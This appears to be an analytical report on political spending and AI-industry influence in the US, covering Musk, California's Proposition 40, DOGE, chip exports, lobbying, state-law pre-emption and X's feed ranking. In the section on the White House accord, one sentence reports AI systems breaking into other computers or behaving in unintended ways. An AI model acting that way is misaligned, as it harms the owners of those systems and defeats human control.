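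Musk said his aim had been to stop Democrats from getting a supermajority, and that he didn't want a Republican one either (Commander, 2026, *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*). By that standard the outcome looks less bad for him, since Trump can still veto bills. But he stated this aim only after Republicans had lost. In October, a spokesman for America PAC said the money would give Republicans "a fighting chance to defy history".

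Alex Keena, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, told Rogelberg that donors mostly buy influence over what a party talks about, and that Musk "basically gets to steer a political party". Researchers could test this by looking for Republican positions that changed after he donated. Musk's more immediate interest may be goodwill, because Tesla and SpaceX are considering a merger that Democrats have signalled they would examine closely, and Trump has said he would protect Musk from investigation.

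Musk's donations also gave Democrats a reason to target him. Democrats will control congressional committees from January and have promised to investigate his businesses and his time in government, where he led a cost-cutting programme. The president cannot veto the committees' subpoenas. Donors who give to both parties, as the AI super PAC networks do, are less likely to be targeted in this way.

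### The same share of an ordinary household's wealth

Musk's fortune has stayed around $1 trillion this year, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). At that value, $486 million is about 0.05 per cent of his fortune, or roughly one dollar in every 2,000.

The median American household had a net worth of $192,900 in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey. The same share of that amount is $94, or $99 using the larger total of $515 million.

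| | Musk | Median household |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth | $1 trillion | $192,900 |
| Share given | 0.0486% | 0.0486% |
| Donation | $486 million | $94 |

The comparison probably overstates how much Musk gave up. Most of a typical household's wealth is in its home and retirement savings, so the $94 might otherwise pay for groceries, while Musk could lose $486 million without changing how he lives. His fortune also changes by far more than that on an ordinary trading day, which may help explain why he could call the spending foolish and suffer no obvious consequences.

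About five million median households would each have to give $94 to match Musk's donations. Unlike Musk, who could decide alone, they would also have to agree on which candidates to support.

### Proposition 40, California's proposed tax on billionaires

California lets citizens put proposed laws directly to voters. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of people worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Income tax reaches a founder's shares mainly when the founder sells them or collects dividends, but this tax would have applied to the shares themselves. Someone with $20 billion in stock would have owed $1 billion and might have had to sell shares to pay it. Mark Zuckerberg arranged a deal with Meta that would have let him pay without losing his ownership stake, and some Meta shareholders sued to block it (Stanciuc, 2026,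 *California rejects billionaire tax after Brin spends $102m to stop it*).

A health workers' union, SEIU United Healthcare Workers West, put the tax on the ballot. It expected California to lose $100 billion in federal health funding over five years. About 90 per cent of the tax revenue would have gone to health care, and the rest to education and food assistance. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst estimated that the tax could raise tens of billions of dollars. Senator Bernie Sanders, the California Democratic Party and several other unions supported it. The union also had an interest in the tax because its members work in the hospitals and clinics that would have received much of the money.

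Brin's committee led the opposition, but many opponents of the tax were not rich. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, argued that a state tax would drive wealthy people and their businesses away, and proposed a national minimum tax on billionaires instead. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association worried about how the state would divide the revenue and how losing its richest residents would affect a budget that depends heavily on their income tax. The San Francisco Democrats voted 17 to 4 against the measure, according to *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026).

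The tax applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so moving away later would not have avoided it. But billionaires who expected the state to tax them again would have had a reason to leave. Some billionaires, including Brin and his Google co-founder Larry Page, began cutting their ties with California before the vote.

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, with about 83 per cent of the estimated vote counted around the time the Associated Press called the race on 9 November. California normally certifies its results in mid-December, so the final margin may differ slightly.

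In the AP Voter Poll, support for the tax, which would have fallen only on billionaires and mostly funded health care, varied more by age than by income. Most voters under 30 supported it, while about 70 per cent of those aged 65 and over opposed it (ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026)). Even voters with household incomes below $100,000 split about equally, and nearly 60 per cent of those with higher incomes were against it.

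### Propositions 41 and 42 and the money against the tax

The billionaires also put two measures on the ballot, Propositions 41 and 42, to cancel the tax if it passed. Proposition 42 bans new taxes on personal property such as business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Under California's constitution, when two conflicting measures pass, the one with more "yes" votes prevails. Brin's side could therefore have lost the vote on Proposition 40 and still blocked the tax.

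Proposition 42 passed. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reported that it had 54 per cent of the vote in the early count. Its campaign told voters that the measure would protect their pensions and retirement accounts. Newsom and unions representing firefighters and police officers endorsed it, although billionaires supplied $159 million of the campaign's funding. Supporters of Proposition 40 have said they may return with another tax in 2028. Both they and the Democratic leaders who said they wanted a better-written wealth tax will now have to deal with Proposition 42 first.

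Sources give two totals for the opposition's money, and both are correct. Brin's committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin. Hong's larger figure of $378.4 million covers what wealthy opponents gave to all the efforts against the tax, including the campaigns for Propositions 41 and 42. Supporters of the tax raised $33.5 million. The two sides together total about $412 million, so any figure above $400 million probably includes the supporters' money.

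The opposition therefore raised 10 or 11 times as much as the supporters, depending on which total you use. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance over Proposition 40. If the $378.4 million includes all of the $159 million for Proposition 42, about $219 million was left for the other two measures, six or seven times what the supporters had. But an advertisement warning that politicians might tax people's savings would probably hurt Proposition 40 whichever measure it named.

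The Supreme Court struck down a limit on gifts to ballot measure committees in 1981, in *Citizens Against Rent Control v. City of Berkeley*, so Brin's donation did not depend on *Citizens United* or *SpeechNow*. The usual argument for limits, that they prevent corruption, does not apply to ballot measures because there is no candidate who could repay a donor with a favour. But winning the vote was itself worth a great deal to Brin, without any favour in return.

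### Why Brin won and Musk lost

Brin's side had a much bigger advantage in money than Musk's. In Texas, advertising spending passed $500 million, and outside groups supporting Paxton accounted for just under half of it, about $239 million. Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter alone, against Paxton's $18 million. His campaign could also buy more advertising per dollar, because federal law entitles candidates to a television station's lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election, while super PACs usually pay more. Votes move in response to a side's spending lead over its opponent, and although Musk probably helped Paxton to compete, he did not give him anything like a tenfold lead.

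Proposition 40 also had no party label on the ballot, and Democratic leaders disagreed about it, so voters had more reason to listen to the campaigns than Texans did when choosing a senator.

Political scientists long believed that campaign spending was more effective at defeating ballot measures than at passing them. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups seldom passed new laws by ballot measure but had more success in blocking them. The usual explanation is that unsure voters stay with the existing law, so opponents need to raise only one serious doubt, while supporters must defend the whole proposal.

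Later research has weakened this conclusion. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser pointed out in *Financing Direct Democracy* (2011) that supporters spend more when a measure is in trouble, which makes their money look useless even if it helps. They studied California measures from 1976 to 2004 with a statistical method meant to correct for this, and found that spending on either side had a large effect. Thomas Stratmann reached a similar result in 2006 by studying television advertising for and against California measures.

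The 2026 results fit both accounts. Money helped defeat Proposition 40 and may also have helped pass Proposition 42. But Proposition 42 stopped a new kind of tax, so a voter who wanted no change had a reason to vote "no" on Proposition 40 and "yes" on Proposition 42.

Proposition 40 would have passed if about 2.8 per cent of voters had switched from "no" to "yes". An advertising advantage of this size could plausibly have changed that many votes, but no study has measured whether it did.

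Both results have good explanations other than money. Paxton ran in a terrible year for Republicans, when voters were unhappy about Trump's performance, high prices and the war with Iran. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost on the same night although Musk had given him only about $5.5 million, so it is hard to blame Paxton's defeat on Musk's involvement. Talarico did tell voters that Musk was "trying to buy Texas", but he had not originally planned to campaign against Musk, and Mesa notes that many voters still admired Musk as an entrepreneur.

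The columnist Dan Walters places the California vote in a long history of voters rejecting or limiting taxes (Walters, 2026, *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*). That history cannot be the whole explanation, because on the same day nearly 59 per cent of California voters backed Proposition 3, which made permanent an income tax on individuals earning more than $360,000 (Echelman, 2026, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*). Hwang, Yu and Kuang conclude that voters will tax the rich in some ways but not others (2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*).

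The campaign against Proposition 40, one of the most expensive opposition campaigns in the state's history, could explain the difference between the two votes. But California had collected the Proposition 3 tax since 2012, so voters knew what it did and had seen that the state survived it. A wealth tax was new to the whole country, and the governor had warned that it would backfire. Comparing the two votes therefore cannot separate the effect of the advertising from that of the tax being untried.

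Brin also stood to gain more directly from his donation than Musk did. *Fortune* estimated that the tax might have cost Brin about $13 billion. His $102 million was 0.8 per cent of that, so the donation made financial sense if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by one percentage point. Musk's $212 million could at best have won one of 100 Senate seats, for someone who might later disagree with him.

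## Influence inside government: appointments, lobbying and contracts

Rich people and companies can also influence the government without swaying voters. They can take official jobs, give money to a president who has already won, hire lobbyists, or sell the state something it would struggle to replace. Musk spent heavily to help elect Trump in 2024, and less than three months after the election he was helping to run a programme that cut the agencies regulating his companies.

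### Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. DOGE was a renamed White House technology office with small teams inside the agencies, not a federal department, which only Congress can create. Trump told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

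Musk's official role was unclear. He was a special government employee, a temporary status that limits someone to 130 days' work a year and allowed him to keep his financial disclosures private. In February a White House official told a court that Musk was only an adviser with no authority to make decisions. Two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. The extent of Musk's authority mattered because the Constitution requires Senate confirmation for the most powerful officials. In March Judge Theodore Chuang found that Musk had probably broken this rule when DOGE closed the headquarters of USAID, the foreign aid agency. An appeals court suspended Chuang's order ten days later.

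The federal civilian workforce shrank by almost a tenth in 2025. About 154,000 employees accepted an offer to resign in return for several months' pay. The government emailed the offer under the subject line "Fork in the Road", which Musk had used at Twitter. The administration also cancelled 83 per cent of USAID's programmes and closed the agency in July.

The savings were much smaller than DOGE claimed. Musk had talked of cutting $2 trillion from a budget of about $7 trillion, and by October 2025 DOGE's website put the total at $214 billion. Much of that came from cancelled contracts, for which DOGE counted all the money an agency could still have committed, even if it never expected to spend it. If an agency could spend up to $100 million under a contract, had committed $60 million and expected to stop at $70 million, cancelling the contract would save about $10 million, but DOGE would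 count $40 million. *Politico* checked $32.7 billion of claimed contract savings in August 2025 and put the real amount at about $1.4 billion. In December *The New York Times* found errors in 28 of DOGE's 40 largest claims. Total federal spending rose that year, mostly because of pensions, health care and interest payments that DOGE had little power to cut.

DOGE's access to personal data may matter more in the long run than the money. A federal judge in Maryland stopped its staff from seeing most individual records at the Social Security Administration, because the government had not explained why the staff needed them. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction in June 2025. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an unapproved outside server. One of them had also signed an agreement to share data with a group that wanted to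 overturn election results in some states.

Musk left the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) at the end of May 2025. He got the job because he had supported Trump, who adopted his idea for an efficiency commission during the campaign and publicly promised that he would lead it. It is much less clear whether the job made Musk's companies richer. Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee estimated that, when Trump took office, the companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential fines and other liabilities from agencies that DOGE could then cut. The Justice Department soon dropped a case accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees, but an administration this hostile to immigration might have dropped it anyway.

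Other decisions went against Musk. The road safety regulator lost staff who worked on self-driving cars, yet in October 2025 it opened a new investigation covering almost 2.9 million Teslas. Congress ended a $7,500 tax credit that had helped Tesla sell cars. The $2.37 billion therefore measures Musk's conflict of interest, not what he gained from it. The conflict was still serious, because the public had to rely on the White House's assurance that Musk would step aside from decisions affecting his companies, without seeing the disclosures that might have let them check it.

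### Investors in White House AI posts

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for Trump, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined as a senior adviser on AI. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can waive the rule if it considers the financial interest too small to affect their judgement. Sacks sold some holdings and received two waivers.

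*The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict and said that government service had cost him money. He could have lost money on some investments and still stand to gain from others. Light national regulation would help AI companies in general, so someone with hundreds of small stakes would benefit even if no single stake looks significant.

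Sacks had favoured light regulation for years, so it is difficult to show that his holdings changed his advice. But an industry doesn't need to persuade an official who already agreed with it before taking office. Sacks had left the post by September 2026, though AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) still listed him as an adviser to Trump, along with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia.

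### Inaugural gifts and chip exports

Federal law sets no limit on donations to the committee that pays for a president's inauguration. Previous presidents often set their own limits, but Trump did not. In 2025 his committee raised about $239 million, more than twice the previous record. Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia gave $1 million each. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave $1 million of his own money.

The Campaign Legal Center calls Trump's fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery" and argues that the AI industry's donations brought it clear policy benefits. The timing weakens part of this argument. Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, but the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, months before these donations.

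A gift that every large company makes may also work more like insurance than a purchase. If Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia all give $1 million, none gains an advantage over the others, but a company that refuses may worry about standing out. That would explain why companies with such different interests gave the same amount. The system would be no healthier, because the gifts would still depend on the government's power to help or harm the companies.

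Nvidia's attempts to sell chips to China are better evidence of what access can achieve. In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. News outlets soon reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, but the administration imposed the restriction days later. In July Huang met Trump again, and Nvidia then announced that the government would allow the sales. In December Trump approved exports of a stronger chip, the H200.

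Huang's repeated arguments, including the claim that a ban would push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, probably mattered more than the dinner, which evidently did not buy the policy by itself. But most people with an opinion on export controls cannot put it to the president in person several times a year. That access is the advantage, as it was in Kalla and Broockman's experiment with congressional offices.

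### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

By September 2026 several AI companies had reported their systems breaking into other computers or behaving in unintended ways, and some of their leaders were calling for a slowdown. On 29 September Trump invited industry leaders to lunch. Huang sat on his right and Musk on his left, according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026). The other guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amodei of Anthropic, whose company had lost a court case against the Pentagon four days earlier.

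OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", promising to set up strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies already did some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

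Trump also said the executives had agreed to spend more on schools near data centres or help reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular".

The administration followed up on 4 October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By mid-October the White House's AI task force had adopted a charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December officials met the six signatories and agreed on a timetable (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for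 their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

The government promised not to restrict the six companies, and they made some commitments with deadlines in return. Earlier that day, Trump had told an audience that he would "never stifle" the technology. The supervision arrangements are stronger evidence of industry influence than this promise, because Trump had long opposed strict AI rules and the companies did not all want the same thing. Amodei had asked for a slowdown, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger. Trump said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord, and each company hires its own auditor. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings could hire a different one next time, unless the task force stops it.

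The accord leaves room for legislation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Companies that have already paid for auditors might find such a law easier to accept, but they could also tell Congress that the auditors make a law unnecessary.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's spending rose from $720,000 to slightly more than $3 million, and Nvidia's grew several times over from $640,000. Meta spent far more, about $26 million in 2025, lobbying on AI as well as subjects such as children's safety, privacy and competition. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported about $1.6 million and OpenAI about $1 million.

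These lobbying sums are small compared with the election spending. The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave Leading the Future about 25 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. However, lobbying reports leave out a lot. They list the bills a company lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, but not which side it took or which officials it met. They also omit people who advise companies on strategy but don't spend enough time in contact with officials to count as lobbyists.

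*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that contacts are a large part of what lobbyists sell. When a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator saw their revenue fall by 24 per cent. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying for the connection.

Companies that pay for connections do not necessarily get the policy they want. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money had only a slight advantage. Defending existing policy helped much more, because opponents of a change can block it in a committee, in either chamber or at the president's desk. AI companies have this advantage when they try to stop a federal safety law, but they lost it when they asked Congress to override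 state laws.

### The campaign to override state AI laws, 2025–26

OpenAI asked the White House for federal pre-emption in March 2025. In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly urged the Senate to keep the ban, and Andreessen Horowitz also supported pre-emption. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, calling it "too blunt".

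The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if each provision is mainly about money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the ban on state AI laws a condition for federal broadband grants, so that a state could keep its laws if it gave up the money. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general objected. Child safety groups warned that the ban would cancel protections for minors. Tennessee has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from the state, agreed on a five-year version of the ban with Cruz but abandoned it a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

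That vote exaggerates the opposition, because the ban was going to fail once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A few days earlier it might have passed narrowly. In December, Republican leaders looked for a way to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but failed again.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose some federal broadband money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Congress can override them, and courts can strike them down if they conflict with federal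 law or the Constitution, but an executive order can only start lawsuits and withhold money.

On 20 March 2026 the White House also sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

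Colorado is the one state where this pressure may have worked. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 law, which required safeguards against discrimination by AI systems. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and legislators had already delayed it, so Colorado might have weakened it without the lawsuits.

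Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with a 269-page draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading AI companies every six months. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

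Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. On 19 November 2026, after the election, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws still apply. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow 30.

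As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any state AI law, and Democrats were about to take over the House. In almost two years of controlling the White House and both chambers, the industry's allies had obtained an executive order, a set of recommendations and a draft agency statement, all of which a later president could withdraw.

This failure counts against the claim that AI companies control the government. Governors and attorneys general did not want to lose their powers, and a Republican Senate could not easily ignore the Republicans among them. Parents' groups and musicians had concerns that senators understood immediately. The industry was also divided, so its defeat is weak evidence of what it could do if Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all wanted the same law.

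The industry's defeat was only partial, because Congress has not passed binding federal safety rules either, which benefits companies that dislike regulation. The fight over pre-emption also took up time that legislators could have spent on such rules, though nobody has shown that the companies intended this.

### SpaceX and the state's dependence on suppliers

Selling to the government gives a company influence if the government cannot easily buy from anyone else. In April 2025 the US Space Force awarded about $13.7 billion in launch contracts, and SpaceX won $5.9 billion, more than either of its two rivals. Musk was working for the White House at the time, but SpaceX already launched far more often than its competitors and could plausibly have won the same share without his job there.

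Musk and Trump quarrelled in public that June. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's contracts, and Musk replied that he would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft NASA could use to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and Trump did not carry out his. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts soon afterwards and reportedly decided that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them.

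AI companies have tried to become similarly hard to replace. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 a year, and Google charged even less. Such low prices make sense if agencies build their work around a product and then find it expensive to switch when the price rises. That same summer, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Having four suppliers made it less dependent on any one of them.

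### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still forbade the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the wording. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

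The designation went well beyond a decision to stop buying from Anthropic, which any customer can make if it dislikes a supplier's terms. It also barred defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work, so Anthropic could lose business with companies that had no complaint about its terms.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In her view, the government was punishing the company for criticising its policy. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks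 the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

The two rulings concern different laws, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the judges saw the same dispute very differently. Katsas's worry is reasonable, because a supplier that updates its software remotely could limit what an army can do, and nobody elected Amodei to decide how the United States conducts surveillance. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and a government that can label a company a security risk for refusing its terms has strong leverage over any critic that sells to it or its contractors.

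OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within a day or so of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., in 2025. Two weeks before the ultimatum, Anthropic had given $20 million to the network opposing Leading the Future. The contract dispute is enough to explain what happened, though the coincidence looks bad. OpenAI accepted wording that Anthropic had rejected, and Google and xAI were also available.

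Chesterman argues that AI is moving political power from governments to companies, and compares the largest of them to the East India Company, which once had its own army. SpaceX fits that comparison better than Anthropic. The government backed down from its threats against SpaceX, which it could not replace, but carried out its threats against Anthropic, which was replaceable.

### Do these cases amount to regulatory capture?

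Regulatory capture happens when an industry takes over the regulation that is supposed to control it. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Licensing rules, for example, can keep newcomers out of a trade.

Critics often use "regulatory capture" for any policy that a company likes. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Policy must repeatedly shift away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended the shift and helped to cause it. An accuser therefore needs an independent account of what the public interest required, because without one even a good decision looks like capture if it favours a company.

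| Case | Policy moved towards the industry | The public lost by it | The industry brought it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE and Musk's companies | At some agencies | Probably, where safety staff left | Musk took part, but his intent is unproven |
| Chip exports to China | Yes | Disputed | Probably, through Huang |
| White House accord | Yes, compared with binding rules | Depends on the audits | Partly |
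| Pre-emption | By executive order but not by law | Disputed | Partly |
| Anthropic's designation | No | Disputed | No |

None of these cases clearly passes all three parts of the test. Chip exports come close, because Huang sought the change, had unusual access and got most of what he wanted. The remaining question is whether the sales harmed the public. People who fear China's military use of AI think they did, while Huang's supporters think keeping China dependent on American chips is safer.

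The United States also has no federal AI regulator for companies to capture in the usual sense. The more relevant problem is what Carpenter calls "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens regulation or prevents it from starting. The accord could become an example if its signatories use it to argue against a law and then choose lenient auditors. Stigler's older version of capture would apply to Anthropic if White is right that the company's safety proposals often disadvantage its competitors.

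Companies can also gain influence by knowing more than officials do. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems officials consider, and nine mentioned control of information. Chesterman reports that around 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, compared with about 20 per cent two decades ago. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research.

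## Ownership of social platforms, news outlets and chatbots

The owner of a social platform, news outlet or chatbot can shape public debate without buying advertisements. A platform's owner can change the rules that determine which posts people see, or ban and reinstate accounts. The owner of a newspaper or broadcaster can choose the editors and tell them what to publish. A chatbot's owner can rewrite its instructions for answering questions about politics.

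Hardly any of this counts as campaign spending. Federal election law exempts news stories, commentary and editorials unless a party or candidate controls the outlet. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment also protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, at least when the platform applies its own standards. A change to the feed of a platform with millions of users may therefore leave no public record, unlike a $1,000 gift to a super PAC.

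### How X ranks posts and treats accounts

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. He said he wanted a "digital town square" where people could argue freely. Users can read posts from accounts they follow, newest first, or use the default "For You" feed, where an algorithm selects the posts. About half of that feed comes from accounts the user does not follow, according to *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024).

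Code that Twitter published in 2023 shows how it ranked posts at the time. A model estimated how likely a user was to like, repost or reply to each post. The program multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5.

Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a pleasant post and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. With likes weighted at 0.5 and replies at 13.5, the post scores 0.05 + 0.0135, or about 0.064. An infuriating post with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.135, or 0.145, so it appears first. If the owner cut the weight on replies to 0.5, the pleasant post would rank first by a wide margin, and users would not see that the weight had changed.

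This kind of formula can produce a political tilt that no one intended. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, describes research on 715 American users in autumn 2024. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of their interactions but disproportionately affected what the feed showed them next. Democrats who argued with posts they disliked were shown more posts like them. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, did not know why the effect was stronger for Democrats. Democrats may reply to opponents more often, or X may have more right-wing posts for them to argue with.

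An owner can also decide who may post. Musk reinstated Donald Trump's account in November 2022 and briefly suspended several journalists a month later, accusing them of endangering his family by revealing his location. In September 2024 X suspended the journalist Ken Klippenstein, who had published a hacked file on JD Vance, saying he had exposed private information. Twitter's previous management had also restricted posts, blocking links to a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son in October 2020. Musk acquired this power with the platform, and its use is at least visible, because suspended users can complain.

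### Did X boost Musk's posts or the right?

Twitter's algorithm already favoured the right before Musk owned the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, some of whom worked at Twitter, found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. A rightward tilt on X today is therefore weak evidence that Musk caused it.

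The evidence that X promoted Musk himself is stronger. In February 2023 he reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after President Biden's Super Bowl post outperformed his own. Musk seemed to confirm the story by posting a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another labelled "Twitter".

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) happened to be collecting data that month for *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, which compared each person's chronological and algorithmic feeds at the same time in a balanced group of 376 Americans. Musk's posts appeared in 94 of the chronological feeds and 179 of the algorithmic ones. Posts from the president's official account, the second most visible, appeared in 74 and 68 respectively. Musk's posts also attracted a lot of engagement, so the algorithm might have favoured them without special help, but the timing fits the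 reported boost.

Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility in the algorithmic feed. That advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues accounted for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether they were verified and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them. So the algorithm probably did not reward conservative opinions as such. This only partly clears Musk, since his own attention was associated with greater reach.

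The suspicion that X changed its ranking for the 2024 election rests mainly on work by Graham and Andrejevic (2024). They compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures, from Donald Trump Jr. to Bernie Sanders, before and after Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July.

| Change after July 2024 | Musk | Other political accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views per post | +138% | +57% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% |
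| Likes | +186% | +130% |

If views of Musk's posts had grown only as fast as those of the other accounts, they would have been about a third lower. But Musk had just become one of the most important people in the campaign, which gave the public a new reason to read him, and a comparison with other accounts cannot control for that. Graham and Andrejevic accept that nobody can be sure of the cause without access to X's systems, and X has restricted researchers' access since Musk took over.

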